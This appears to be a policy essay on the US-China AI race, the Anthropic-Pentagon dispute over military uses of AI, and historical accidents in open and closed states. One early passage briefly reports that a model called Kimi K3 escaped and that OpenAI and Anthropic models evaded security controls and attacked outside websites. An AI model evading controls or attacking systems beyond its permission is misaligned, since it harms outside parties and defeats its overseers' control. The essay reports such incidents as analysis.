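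His account of the story's origin is a little too simple. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing a race to 2017, after China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American companies may have exaggerated the plan, but they did not invent it. Even a false story could also lead to a real race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) endorses Ó hÉigeartaigh's view of who promotes the story, but warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. By June 2026, Ferguson saw two barely controlled races in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers.

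A model's capability also matters. Kimi K3 escaped in the same year that OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their own models had evaded security controls and attacked outside websites. These incidents in both countries suggest that more capable systems fail in new ways under either form of government. They cannot show that such failures are equally common in both, because the number of known incidents depends on who reports them.

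Secrecy is also a problem outside China. In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a discussion on LessWrong, one contributor argued that Chinese censorship would hide early warnings of dangerous AI. Another replied that leading laboratories everywhere publish little and are "equally opaque". Vinh Nguyen, in his half of the article with Ferren, writes that only the companies that build advanced models can see what they are capable of, so the US government depends on their cooperation. But an American engineer can take a complaint to a newspaper or a member of Congress with much less fear of prison than a Chinese engineer, a difference the LessWrong reply leaves out.

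Competition and the form of government may also worsen each other's effects. A race shortens testing in every country that takes part, and people who fear officials may not report the faults that hurried engineers missed. Knight and Singer, whose article mainly calls for cooperation, provide evidence that politics has an effect of its own. They say that Beijing's long concern with political content led regulators and companies to concentrate on the Party's priorities. That choice had little to do with competition from abroad.

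### What rivals can share

If safety depends largely on technique and working habits, one country can learn it from another without changing its system of government. Jeffrey Ding, who studies how this happened in other dangerous industries, told Schmidt Sciences that much of the important work in aviation and nuclear safety went through international industry associations. One airline's crash damages the reputation of all airlines, so the stronger companies have reason to help the weaker ones improve. Members share incident reports in private, and Ding's early findings suggest that peer pressure works better than public exposure. This weakens the assumption that a technology needs a free press to become safe. But AI companies may have less reason to help one another, since a failure at DeepSeek might send its customers to OpenAI.

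Governments have also helped their enemies with safety. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) examines the history of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Earlier contacts between the United States and the Soviet Union helped them cooperate on these locks, while a lack of such contacts hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances favoured sharing. AI safety techniques are harder to share than the locks were, because many of them have other uses too.

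Sheehan would judge each technique by how much it adds to a model's safety compared with its capability. If a method made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he writes, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Knight and Singer would share testing methods but withhold the results. For example, the two countries could discuss how to run a safe laboratory study of whether AI helps a novice make a dangerous compound, without revealing which prompts had got a model to help.

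Both proposals depend on having the right people in the talks, though neither requires trust. Knight and Singer say that official talks in Geneva in May 2024 failed because the United States sent technical experts while China sent diplomats who were more concerned with foreign policy and controls on chips. Sheehan warns that when the two sides know nothing of each other's safeguards, each will assume that the other is racing recklessly.

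### Reckless rivals and weaker standards at home

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that Americans who make that assumption about China may use it to relax their own rules. They accuse Drexel and Kelley, as well as AI companies and some AI safety organisations, of using the supposed arms race to drop established limits on risk.

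Khlaaf and West's model of better practice is the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr devised ways to decide how much risk from a technology the public should bear. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Elected representatives, regulators and experts all helped set American safety limits, and engineers could then test a design against those limits. No such agreement exists for AI, and Khlaaf and West argue that companies now set the limits themselves.

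They also draw on Starr's view that autocracies and armed forces put the welfare of the regime above preventing harm to individuals, and that government by technical experts is a mark of autocracy. On this reasoning, the United States would adopt an authoritarian approach to risk in order to defeat an authoritarian rival. It might also weaken its own forces, since an enemy could exploit the flaws in hastily adopted AI.

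The history supports Khlaaf and West on one important point, that American engineers managed to set safety limits during an arms race with a dangerous opponent. But an executive may exaggerate Chinese recklessness to escape regulation even if Chinese laboratories really are reckless. His motives are a reason to check his claim, but only evidence from the laboratories can settle whether it is true. Khlaaf and West's case for firm limits at home does not depend on how careful China's developers are.

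The American order of June 2026 shows how rivalry can weaken a safety measure. An earlier draft gave the government ninety days to review new models. Sheehan reports that Trump cancelled the signing hours before the ceremony because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. Two weeks later he signed an order that allowed thirty days. But his stated worry was American competitiveness, so he would have had the same reason to cancel even if every Chinese laboratory had been cautious.

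Both American parties talk this way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing that May where Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the senators for sensible regulation that would not slow his industry down. Sheehan answers that China had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and largely caught up with the United States in that time. He does not think the rules caused this. He partly credits China's supply of researchers, the engineering resources of its large companies, and the way Beijing regulated, issuing narrow rules quickly and leaving details to technical standards that companies helped to shape. China's experience makes it hard to argue that a few weeks of testing would make the United States lose the race.

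### Keeping a lead and spending it

A reckless rival can also be a reason for more safety work. On this argument, a careful country should stay well ahead so that it can afford to slow down when its systems become dangerous. A simple model separates this from the argument for hurrying. Suppose that only the first country to build a very powerful system matters. Let q be the probability that the home country is first, s the chance that its system causes a catastrophe, and t the same chance for the rival's system:

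total risk = q × s + (1 − q) × t

The figures below are invented.

| | q | s | t | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even race, home country careful | 50% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Even race, home country hurries | 80% | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Even race, both hurry | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Home country ahead, but hurries | 95% | 10% | 20% | 10.5% |
| Home country ahead and careful | 80% | 5% | 20% | 8% |

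In an even race, hurrying lowers the risk by half a percentage point, but the country loses far more than that if its rival speeds up in response. Even if the rival doesn't respond, hurrying helps only if t is above about 18%, which would make the rival more than three times as dangerous as a careful home country. If t were 10%, hurrying would raise the total risk from 7.5% to 10%. Whether hurrying helps therefore depends heavily on whether the claim about the rival is true. A lead brings the largest benefit, but only if the country uses it to be careful.

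A country can seek a lead without a crash programme. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which opposes a race to superintelligence, distinguishes such a race from the pursuit of a general technological advantage. A country can also widen its lead by slowing its rival. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it lost access to overseas computing power. American restrictions on such access might give the United States more time without pushing its laboratories to work faster, though they could also convince Beijing that it is in a race.

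Assuming that only the first system matters makes the argument look stronger than it is. A contributor to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* thought that people seldom face a choice between American and Chinese AGI, and more often choose whether China builds it three to six months after the United States or six to twelve. On that view, a lead mostly postpones the danger from a reckless rival. It removes the danger only if the leading country uses the time to develop safeguards that the rival will adopt, or defences that work against the rival's systems.

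Many people want America to stay ahead for reasons unrelated to preventing accidents. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. A government could accept this argument about who should hold power without using any of its lead for testing. When Trump cancelled the first version of his order, he gave the American lead as his reason for avoiding a longer review. He cut sixty days from the review, even though a lead is supposed to allow time for such checks.

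## The arguments over whether AI companies should serve the military

People also often cite rivalry with China as a reason for American AI companies to work for the armed forces. People in the industry and the government have taken four main positions on such work. Some would refuse all weapons work, and others would sell to the military but rule out particular uses. Some executives think technology companies have a duty to help defend democratic states. The Trump administration holds that companies selling AI to the Pentagon must allow every lawful use.

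### Refusing all weapons work

In April 2018 some 3,000 Google employees sent an open letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to pull the company out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme, and to promise that it would never build "warfare technology". Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reproduces the full text. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees answered that the military could easily use it to help with those tasks once Google had delivered it, and that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties".

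Much of the letter was about Google itself. The employees feared that Maven would damage the company's brand, its recruitment and its users' trust. They added that Google's history, its reach and its motto, "don't be evil", set it apart from Microsoft and Amazon, which were also taking part. These concerns would not keep a specialist arms company from doing the same work, and only the letter's claim about moral responsibility applies to every supplier.

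Academics made a more general case in *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, an open letter published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. By 25 June 2018 it had 1,179 signatures, including those of the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the linguist Noam Chomsky. The letter objected to "signature strikes", in which the military chooses people to kill based on patterns in surveillance footage rather than anything they are known to have done. The academics argued that this problem came from a lack of accountability, which better image analysis would not solve. They also predicted that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to reduce human review, until drones killed without supervision. They wanted an international treaty to ban such weapons.

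Peter Asaro, one of the first to sign, asked whether a global company should strengthen one country's military dominance. The academics thought Google's responsibilities should extend to users everywhere, and they worried that it might combine users' personal data with military surveillance. A Pakistani Gmail user has good reason to object if his messages help the American military choose targets, but less obvious grounds, as a customer, to object to software that analyses only the military's own footage.

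Anyone who refuses all military work also has to decide what counts as military work. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use* (2026) reports that 1.2 million people used the Pentagon's new AI platform in about its first two months. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. People used the platform for research and to produce documents, spreadsheets and job descriptions. Few people would call a job description warfare technology, although the time saved by using AI to write one may free an officer to plan an attack. The employees' letter would probably permit such work, but the academics asked Google not to develop military technologies at all.

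### Refusing particular uses

Anthropic took a narrower position in February 2026, when its chief executive explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* why he would not accept the Pentagon's terms (Amodei, 2026). He wanted AI to help democracies defeat "our autocratic adversaries", and said the armed forces already used Claude, Anthropic's model, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he would not supply Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

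Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he thought AI was not yet reliable enough to run them. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's models would endanger soldiers and civilians. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the weapons more reliable, but it had not accepted. He opposed mass surveillance because he thought it threatened people's rights. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. He argued that where such surveillance was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up with AI.

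Technical progress would therefore weaken Amodei's case against autonomous weapons but strengthen his case against surveillance, because a more capable model compiles a better dossier. Engineers can test how often a model mistakes a farmer for a soldier, but not whether a government ought to keep dossiers on its citizens. The academics of 2018 would reject his view of weapons even if the tests went well, since they expected reliable software to make commanders less careful about human review.

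Amodei's concern for privacy also didn't extend abroad, since he supported lawful foreign intelligence. But according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026), Anthropic's general usage policy forbade customers to design weapons with Claude or to track anyone's location without consent, whatever the person's nationality. A spokesperson had said that government users must follow the policy too. The Pentagon therefore had some reason to wonder whether Anthropic would stop at two exceptions.

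### A duty to defend democratic states

In *Good for Google, Bad for America*, Peter Thiel (2019) attacked Google for leaving Maven a year after opening an AI laboratory in Beijing. Thiel was an early investor in the AI company DeepMind and co-founded Palantir, which sells software to defence and intelligence agencies. He called AI "a military technology" and thought its power lay in fairly mundane tasks, such as analysing images and data, that any army would find useful. He also claimed that China's policy of civil-military fusion required researchers to share all work done in China with the PLA.

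Thiel objected both to Google's research in Beijing and to its refusal to work for the Pentagon, but the two complaints need different remedies. If the research helps the PLA, Google could close the laboratory and still refuse Pentagon work. To show that Google should also work for the Pentagon, Thiel needed to explain why a company owes its own country more than staying away from that country's rivals.

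Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska argue in *The Technological Republic* (2025) that the technology industry has an "affirmative obligation" to support the state that made its rise possible. Karp runs Palantir and Zamiska is one of his senior executives, so they have a commercial interest in military work. The American government paid for much of the early research behind the internet, and for a time after the Second World War the navy's ballistic missiles all came from Santa Clara County, in what is now Silicon Valley. Karp and Zamiska write that today's engineers enjoy the protection of American power but bear none of its burdens.

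The charge that engineers bear none of the costs is exaggerated, since they pay taxes, as do most Americans who never serve in the armed forces. Owing a general debt to the country also doesn't settle what a company must supply. Karp and Zamiska write that Silicon Valley could never have risen without the protection of individual rights against the state. If its companies owe their success partly to that protection, they have a reason to help defend the country and a reason not to help the government spy on its citizens.

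Karp and Zamiska disagree with the academics of 2018 about whom a technology company should serve. The academics base their argument on Google's users, who live all over the world. Karp and Zamiska think Silicon Valley's leading companies made a strategic mistake when they began to act as if they existed outside the country that built them.

### Supplying every lawful use

The Department of War (2026) set out the administration's position in a strategy memorandum that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 9 January. Hegseth ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in all contracts for AI services within 180 days. He told them to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses. The memorandum described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and said that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". Hegseth wanted the armed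 forces to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, defended these terms on democratic grounds. He told reporters that Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, and that it is "not democratic" for a company to impose further rules of its own. Hegseth was harsher in a post on X, which Tina Nguyen (2026) reproduced in *Defense secretary Pete Hegseth designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. He accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide.

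Michael also had practical worries. He said in The Daily Wire's *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown in Trump's War Department* that he could not predict everything the military might do with AI over the next twenty years. He also feared that a supplier might disapprove of an operation and shut down its model halfway through, endangering troops who relied on it. Ma (2026) reports in Fortune that the extent of the Pentagon's reliance on Anthropic had shocked officials. Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic's Rival* (2026) found in Michael's financial disclosures that he had a personal interest in the outcome, a stake worth millions of dollars in a competitor of Anthropic. His stake is a reason to check his account of the negotiations, but it does not affect the logic of his argument about democracy.

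That argument is weaker for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Congress has passed laws on surveillance, though they leave large gaps. The rules on autonomy that Michael cited are mostly the department's own regulations, which it can rewrite without Congress. Hegseth's memorandum also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Within the laws of war, an "all lawful uses" contract therefore lets the Pentagon decide how far to automate killing. A company that refused to supply fully autonomous weapons would be overriding Hegseth's policy more than any decision of Congress.

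### What a rival's conduct can justify

The simplest form of the argument from rivalry is that China will build military AI whatever American companies do, so those companies should help the United States build it too. If China develops an AI system that can find American submarines, for example, the United States has a strong reason to acquire a defence against it, and perhaps a similar system of its own.

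Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, told a congressional subcommittee that China also uses AI to combine social media posts, camera footage and facial recognition to find dissidents. A rival's progress can justify acquiring a capability without justifying every use of it. Using AI to watch Americans in this way would not protect them from the Chinese army. It might catch some Chinese spies, but Amodei already allowed counterintelligence work and objected only to mass surveillance.

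Autonomous weapons are a harder case. Michael gave the example of a hypersonic missile from China that American forces would have 90 seconds to shoot down. A person may be too slow to approve each shot, and a ban on all fully autonomous weapons, read literally, would cover the system that intercepts the missile. But Anthropic's restriction applied only to Claude, and the Pentagon could run its missile defences on other software. The example also doesn't address Amodei's point about reliability, because a missile defence has to work as well as be fast.

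People on both sides appeal to the difference between democracies and authoritarian states. Thiel and Karp use it to argue for arming democracies, though they are concerned mainly with who will hold power, not with whether Chinese AI is more likely to malfunction. Amodei uses it to argue both for arming democracies and for limiting what they do with AI. Any claim that a democracy will handle military AI more safely depends on courts, legislators and reporters who can find mistakes and force the government to correct them.

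Guariglia warned that when an intelligence agency uses a private company's model, state secrets and trade secrets may together prevent plaintiffs and independent auditors from examining its data and decisions. This would reduce the safety asymmetry where the government most needed correcting. Hegseth's willingness to accept imperfect alignment in exchange for speed could also reduce it, since haste was one reason Drexel and Kelley expected accidents in China.

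Michael could reply that democracies differ from authoritarian states mainly because voters choose who governs, and that nobody voted for Anthropic. Elections are part of the difference, and they support his view that the government should set military policy. But authoritarian states also lack institutions that can safely refuse the government, such as companies that can turn down its contracts.

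### Whether another supplier will step in

Both sides also argue about whether a refusal changes anything. If another company will supply an equivalent model, the refusing company loses the contract and the military does what it planned anyway. Whether this happens depends on how many companies can do the work and how many are willing. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If one of the four refuses a particular use, and each of the other three independently has a 50% chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one accepts is about 88%. If each has a 20% chance, it is about 49%.

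In practice, companies' decisions affect one another. One company's refusal may encourage employees elsewhere to resist, or it may leave profitable work that a competitor quickly takes. Liang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* that OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's post.

An AI company's refusal to supply the military can cause a delay even if another company eventually takes its place, because replacing a model takes time after the new contract is signed. Claude was reportedly the only frontier model that the Pentagon had authorised for its classified networks at the time, and Hegseth allowed up to six months for the transition to another supplier. Such a delay may matter if Congress is considering a law or engineers are about to finish a test.

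The argument also means that the Pentagon and other critics cannot consistently call Anthropic's refusal both futile and dangerous. If other suppliers can easily replace Anthropic, its refusal does little harm to national defence. If they cannot, the refusal may endanger troops, but it also affects what the military can do. Amodei saw a similar contradiction in the Pentagon's threats. It had threatened to label Anthropic a security risk, and also to invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove its safeguards, as if Claude were essential to national security.

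Another company may replace one that withdraws from military work, but that does not settle whether the first should have taken part. Someone who believes that a particular strike would be murder should not help with it just because a colleague is willing to. The availability of other suppliers matters more for someone who objects mainly to the consequences, which may be worse if a careless company replaces a careful one.

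### Companies are unelected

Hegseth and Michael are right that nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If the company could decide which wars the United States fought, or overrule a commander during one, it would hold a power that belongs to elected officials. But a company that declines to sell its product for a certain use does not forbid the government from pursuing that use by other means. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon was free to choose a different contractor, and offered to help with the transition. A judge who ruled for Anthropic in August also left the Pentagon free to switch contractors by lawful means, according to MeriTalk.

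A refusal is harder to distinguish from a veto when the military has only one adequate supplier. If no other model could do the job, Anthropic's refusal would in effect decide whether the military could do it at all. This is the best reason for the Pentagon to worry about depending on Anthropic. The Pentagon could reduce that dependence by keeping several suppliers ready or building up its own expertise, without requiring every company to accept every lawful use.

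Michael feared a shutdown during an operation. Commanders can plan around a limit that both sides agree on in advance, but an unexpected refusal in combat could lead to deaths. Amodei said that Anthropic had never tried to limit the military's use of its technology in an ad hoc way, and a contract could forbid the company to withdraw the model without notice. Even then, a model trained to decline certain requests might also decline a legitimate one in an emergency.

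Emelia Probasco of CSET thought that the Pentagon was treating an ordinary conversation as a challenge to its authority. She told DefenseScoop that Anthropic might reasonably ask how the military was using a new and unpredictable technology, so that it could help the military use it safely. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official for AI policy, blamed the dispute on distrust on both sides. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic digs in on maintaining guardrails against the unethical use* quotes him as saying that Anthropic did not trust the Pentagon to use its model appropriately, and the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic to allow every relevant use.

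The academics of 2018 had also complained that technology companies were unelected, but they were objecting to Google's entry into military work without public debate. The complaint can therefore count against a company that serves the military as well as one that refuses. It is a reason for public institutions to set military policy, but a duty to sell to the military needs some further basis, such as a law that compels the company or a convincing version of Karp and Zamiska's argument about what technology companies owe the country.

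### Leaving the limits to Congress

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, supported Anthropic but argued after the contract collapsed that privacy should not depend on the "whims of CEOs" or on private bargaining between companies and the government. A chief executive may change his mind or be replaced. A law would bind every supplier and agency, whatever their contracts allowed.

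Guariglia, an EFF policy analyst, argued in June that existing law was no longer enough. Before smartphones, the cost of following people protected most of them from surveillance. Now an agency can combine someone's web history, social media activity and phone location to infer that the person attends a particular mosque, without any prior evidence of a crime. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) similarly argued that the Pentagon's terms, which permit any legal use, give it sweeping discretion when Congress has set no clear limits.

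Guariglia urged Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop the government from buying data that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House of Representatives passed the bill in 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not. The bill would address Amodei's example of purchased records, but it would not regulate autonomous weapons or stop agencies from using AI to analyse data obtained in other ways.

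Even a well-written law might do little to restrain officials if they can reinterpret it in secret. Guariglia told the subcommittee that the government had relied on secret interpretations of national security statutes to spy on Americans. For that reason, he also asked for judicial oversight and more disclosure to Congress and the public. Congress might also vote to allow the uses that Anthropic opposes. The company could then no longer say that the law had failed to keep up, though it could still decline to sell.

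Both Anthropic and the Pentagon accept in principle that Congress may decide. Amodei has said he believes it is "Congress's job" to deal with domestic mass surveillance, and Michael told The Daily Wire, "If Congress wants to act, great." They disagree about who should set the limits until it does. Michael thinks the Pentagon should follow existing law and its own policies. In a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, EFF (2026) and other groups argued that a company may reasonably insist on its own safeguards until Congress acts, and EFF added that the company must be able to do so without retribution. This disagreement matters more the longer Congress fails to act, because whatever rule applies in the meantime becomes the actual policy.

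## What accidents in other fields show about open and closed states

The case for arming democracies rests partly on the belief that open societies find and correct their mistakes. AI is too new to provide much evidence, but nuclear power, germ research, public health and aviation have decades of records. Drexel and Kelley used disasters in some of these fields to warn about Chinese AI, but they mostly chose ones in closed states. It would be fairer to ask who knew of each danger, whom they told, and whether people in open states did any better.

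### What Chernobyl's operators did not know

On 30 November 1975, an accident at the Leningrad nuclear power plant released radiation. The reactor was an RBMK, the Soviet design later used at Chernobyl. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in one of its fuel channels. The following May, members of a government commission understood that the design itself was at fault, and they recommended more work on the emergency shutdown system. But according to a 1991 Soviet inquiry, nobody told the people in charge of running RBMK plants the real cause. The inquiry's findings appear in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a study by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

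The RBMK reactor had two dangerous features. The first was that water in its core absorbed some of the neutrons that keep a nuclear reaction going, so when the water boiled into steam, the reaction could speed up and boil more water. The second was the design of its control rods. Each rod had a section that absorbed neutrons and a graphite section below it. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite. Dropping the rod back in replaced this water with graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons. An emergency shutdown could therefore begin with a power surge in the lower part of the core, before the absorbing section arrived.

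After the Leningrad accident, a new rule required operators to shut down the reactor if the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods remained in the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff there thought the rule was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core. Dyatlov went to prison for his part in the disaster and had a motive to blame the designers, but the IAEA's advisers agreed that the operators had not understood why the rule mattered for safety.

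In 1983, tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania revealed the problem with the rods. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised changes but never made them. Apparently, many people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl had withdrawn almost all the rods during a test. When they shut the reactor down, the rods probably helped to destroy it, although the IAEA's advisers could not be certain what started the power surge.

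Chernobyl is a poor example of junior staff hiding bad news from their superiors, because the experts knew about the design problem in 1976 and kept it from the operators. In 1983 the warning reached the plants, but nobody acted on it. Solutions were also available. The improvements that the designers announced less than six weeks after the disaster included some that engineers had proposed years before.

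Soviet experts were only partly frank afterwards. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, they mainly blamed the operators. They admitted that the reactor's response to steam had contributed, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reported at the time, but they left out the effect of the control rods. Western analysts could not reproduce the explosion from the Soviet figures, so they looked for another cause and proposed the rod effect. Soviet experts acknowledged it the following year.

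### Sverdlovsk, SARS and Wuhan

In April 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. According to UTMB, a medical school in Texas, a maintenance worker had removed an air filter, and nobody replaced it before production resumed. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reports that Soviet and Russian officials blamed diseased meat or natural causes for ten years.

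Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, disproved the official story that bad meat had caused the outbreak by mapping where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone that ran from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city, and livestock had died farther along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak, and bad meat would not have produced cases along that line.

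The Soviet leadership probably knew the truth much earlier. American intelligence found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the site, and signs that the defence minister had visited the city, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. Sverdlovsk is therefore good evidence of censorship but weak evidence that rulers believe their subordinates' lies.

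China's two epidemics are better examples of the information problem. Doctors in Guangdong province began to see cases of SARS, a new and deadly pneumonia, in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization until February 2003. In April the health minister insisted that it was under control. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, then told journalists that Beijing's military hospitals had far more patients than the official count. On 20 April the government dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's count of confirmed cases from 37 to 339.

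China then built an electronic system so that hospitals could report infectious diseases to the national authorities without going through local officials. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that when a new pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, hospitals still deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the system. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues. The Associated Press found that national health officials privately told the provinces on 14 January to prepare for a pandemic, six days before they warned the public that the virus was spreading between people.

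After that, Beijing locked down Wuhan within three days. Many democracies had weeks of public warning and still prepared badly, and more than a million Americans eventually died of COVID-19. A free press can warn a government without making it act. These four disasters come from two communist states, both with unusually strong control over local officials' careers, so they are a narrow basis for conclusions about authoritarian government in general.

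### What officials send up and what they leave out

Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, measured how often officials hide bad news, which case histories cannot show. They used emails leaked from the propaganda department of one Chinese prefecture, a level of government between the province and the county. The department collected citizens' online complaints and was supposed to pass important ones to the province. But its officials owed their careers to the prefecture's leaders, who had the most to lose from some of the complaints.

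Between January and November 2014, the department recorded 1,412 distinct complaints and sent 590 of them to the province. Whether it sent a complaint depended heavily on whom the complaint accused.

| Subject of complaint | Recorded | Sent to province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing in counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
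| Wrongdoing in other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| All complaints | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |

Pan and Chen counted a county as tied to the leadership if at least two of the prefecture's top officials had been born or worked there. They then allowed for other explanations, such as how angry a complaint was, whether the writer had witnessed the problem, and whether solving it needed the province's help. Complaints against the prefecture were still 21 percentage points less likely to reach the province.

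The department misled the province mostly by omission. The complaints it forwarded were real, which made the deception hard to punish, and it could still meet its targets for regular reporting. Most of the complaints it held back remained visible on national websites that the prefecture could not censor. The province could have found them there, but it relied on its subordinates to read the websites. A government may therefore miss complaints that it allows people to make in public.

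The earlier model of how faults get corrected used r, the chance that someone reports a fault to a person who can fix it. The prefecture forwarded 22% of complaints against itself and 43% of other complaints. If reports of technical faults followed the same pattern and nothing else differed, a fault that embarrassed local leaders would recur about twice as many times before anyone corrected it. That is a large assumption, because an official has more to fear from an accusation of theft than from a broken sensor. Pan and Chen also had emails from only one prefecture, could not fully authenticate them, and had no record of phone calls or private meetings.

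False reports can have much worse results. Pan and Chen cite Kung and Chen (2011) on the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. Provincial leaders with more to gain from promotion were more likely to falsify grain procurement figures, and more people died as a result.

### Death ceilings

A government can try to make officials care about safety by tying their promotions to it. In 2004 China gave each province "death ceilings", which were limits on deaths from different categories of accident. Exceeding a ceiling hurt officials' chances of promotion. Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, looked at how close reported deaths came to these ceilings.

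Suppose a province can expect about 100 deaths a year and has a ceiling of 100. If deaths occur independently, it has about a 4% chance of exactly 100 deaths and almost the same chance of exactly 101. Better safety would reduce both chances in much the same way, so honest counts should show no sudden change at the ceiling. Fisman and Wang found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category, with too few provinces reporting totals just above it.

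They say only that the pattern suggests manipulation, and they are right to be cautious. A governor nearing his limit in December might close dangerous mines until January, which would save lives and also produce a break at the limit. But such efforts would have to be very well timed to stop deaths just short of the limit in one category after another. Recording a death in another category, or leaving it out, is much easier.

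The ceilings may have improved safety as well. Reported deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials incentives for safety, and Fisman and Wang think the incentives at the two levels reinforced each other. But giving more officials these incentives could also lead more of them to hide deaths. If actual deaths fell 10%, from 1,000 to 900, while the share recorded fell from 90% to 70%, the official total would fall 30%, from 900 to 630.

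### Evidence that officials do not control

Hiding accidents makes a government look safer, so official figures can mislead. Archives and leaks can mislead too, because they reveal more about some governments than others. Historians learned many details of Soviet disasters because the Soviet Union collapsed, but similar details about a surviving regime may still be secret. Researchers need a measure that officials cannot change.

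In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martinez compared satellite measurements of the light that cities and factories give off at night with the economic growth that governments reported. Night lights generally get brighter as an economy grows, and governments cannot easily falsify the satellite data. If all governments were equally honest, the same increase in light should on average correspond to the same reported growth in dictatorships and democracies.

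Martinez compared reported economic growth with light at night in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. A country that really grew by 2% would report 2.7%, according to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute. Autocracies might instead have different kinds of economies, in which growth produces less light, but the gap remained after Martinez allowed for differences in economic structure and development. It also widened when governments had more reason to exaggerate. Martinez's working paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), gives years of low growth and the run-up to elections as examples. Differences in industry are unlikely to explain a gap that changes with the timing of elections.

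Martinez's results show that authoritarian governments in many countries, not just China, publish less reliable figures. They don't show whether the rulers themselves are fooled. Li Keqiang, a Chinese premier, allegedly admitted that his country's growth figures were unreliable, which suggests that they did not fool him. But fear can keep a ruler from getting honest figures at all. The Soviet state executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because it disliked their results, which gave their successors a strong reason to produce results it would like.

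Researchers can rarely study accidents from space, but some disasters leave evidence that a government can't control. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl on 28 April 1986, before Moscow had announced the accident. Earthquakes are also hard to hide, though a government can more easily hide the death toll. In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn compared disaster deaths in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths, and democracies also had fewer deaths than other states.

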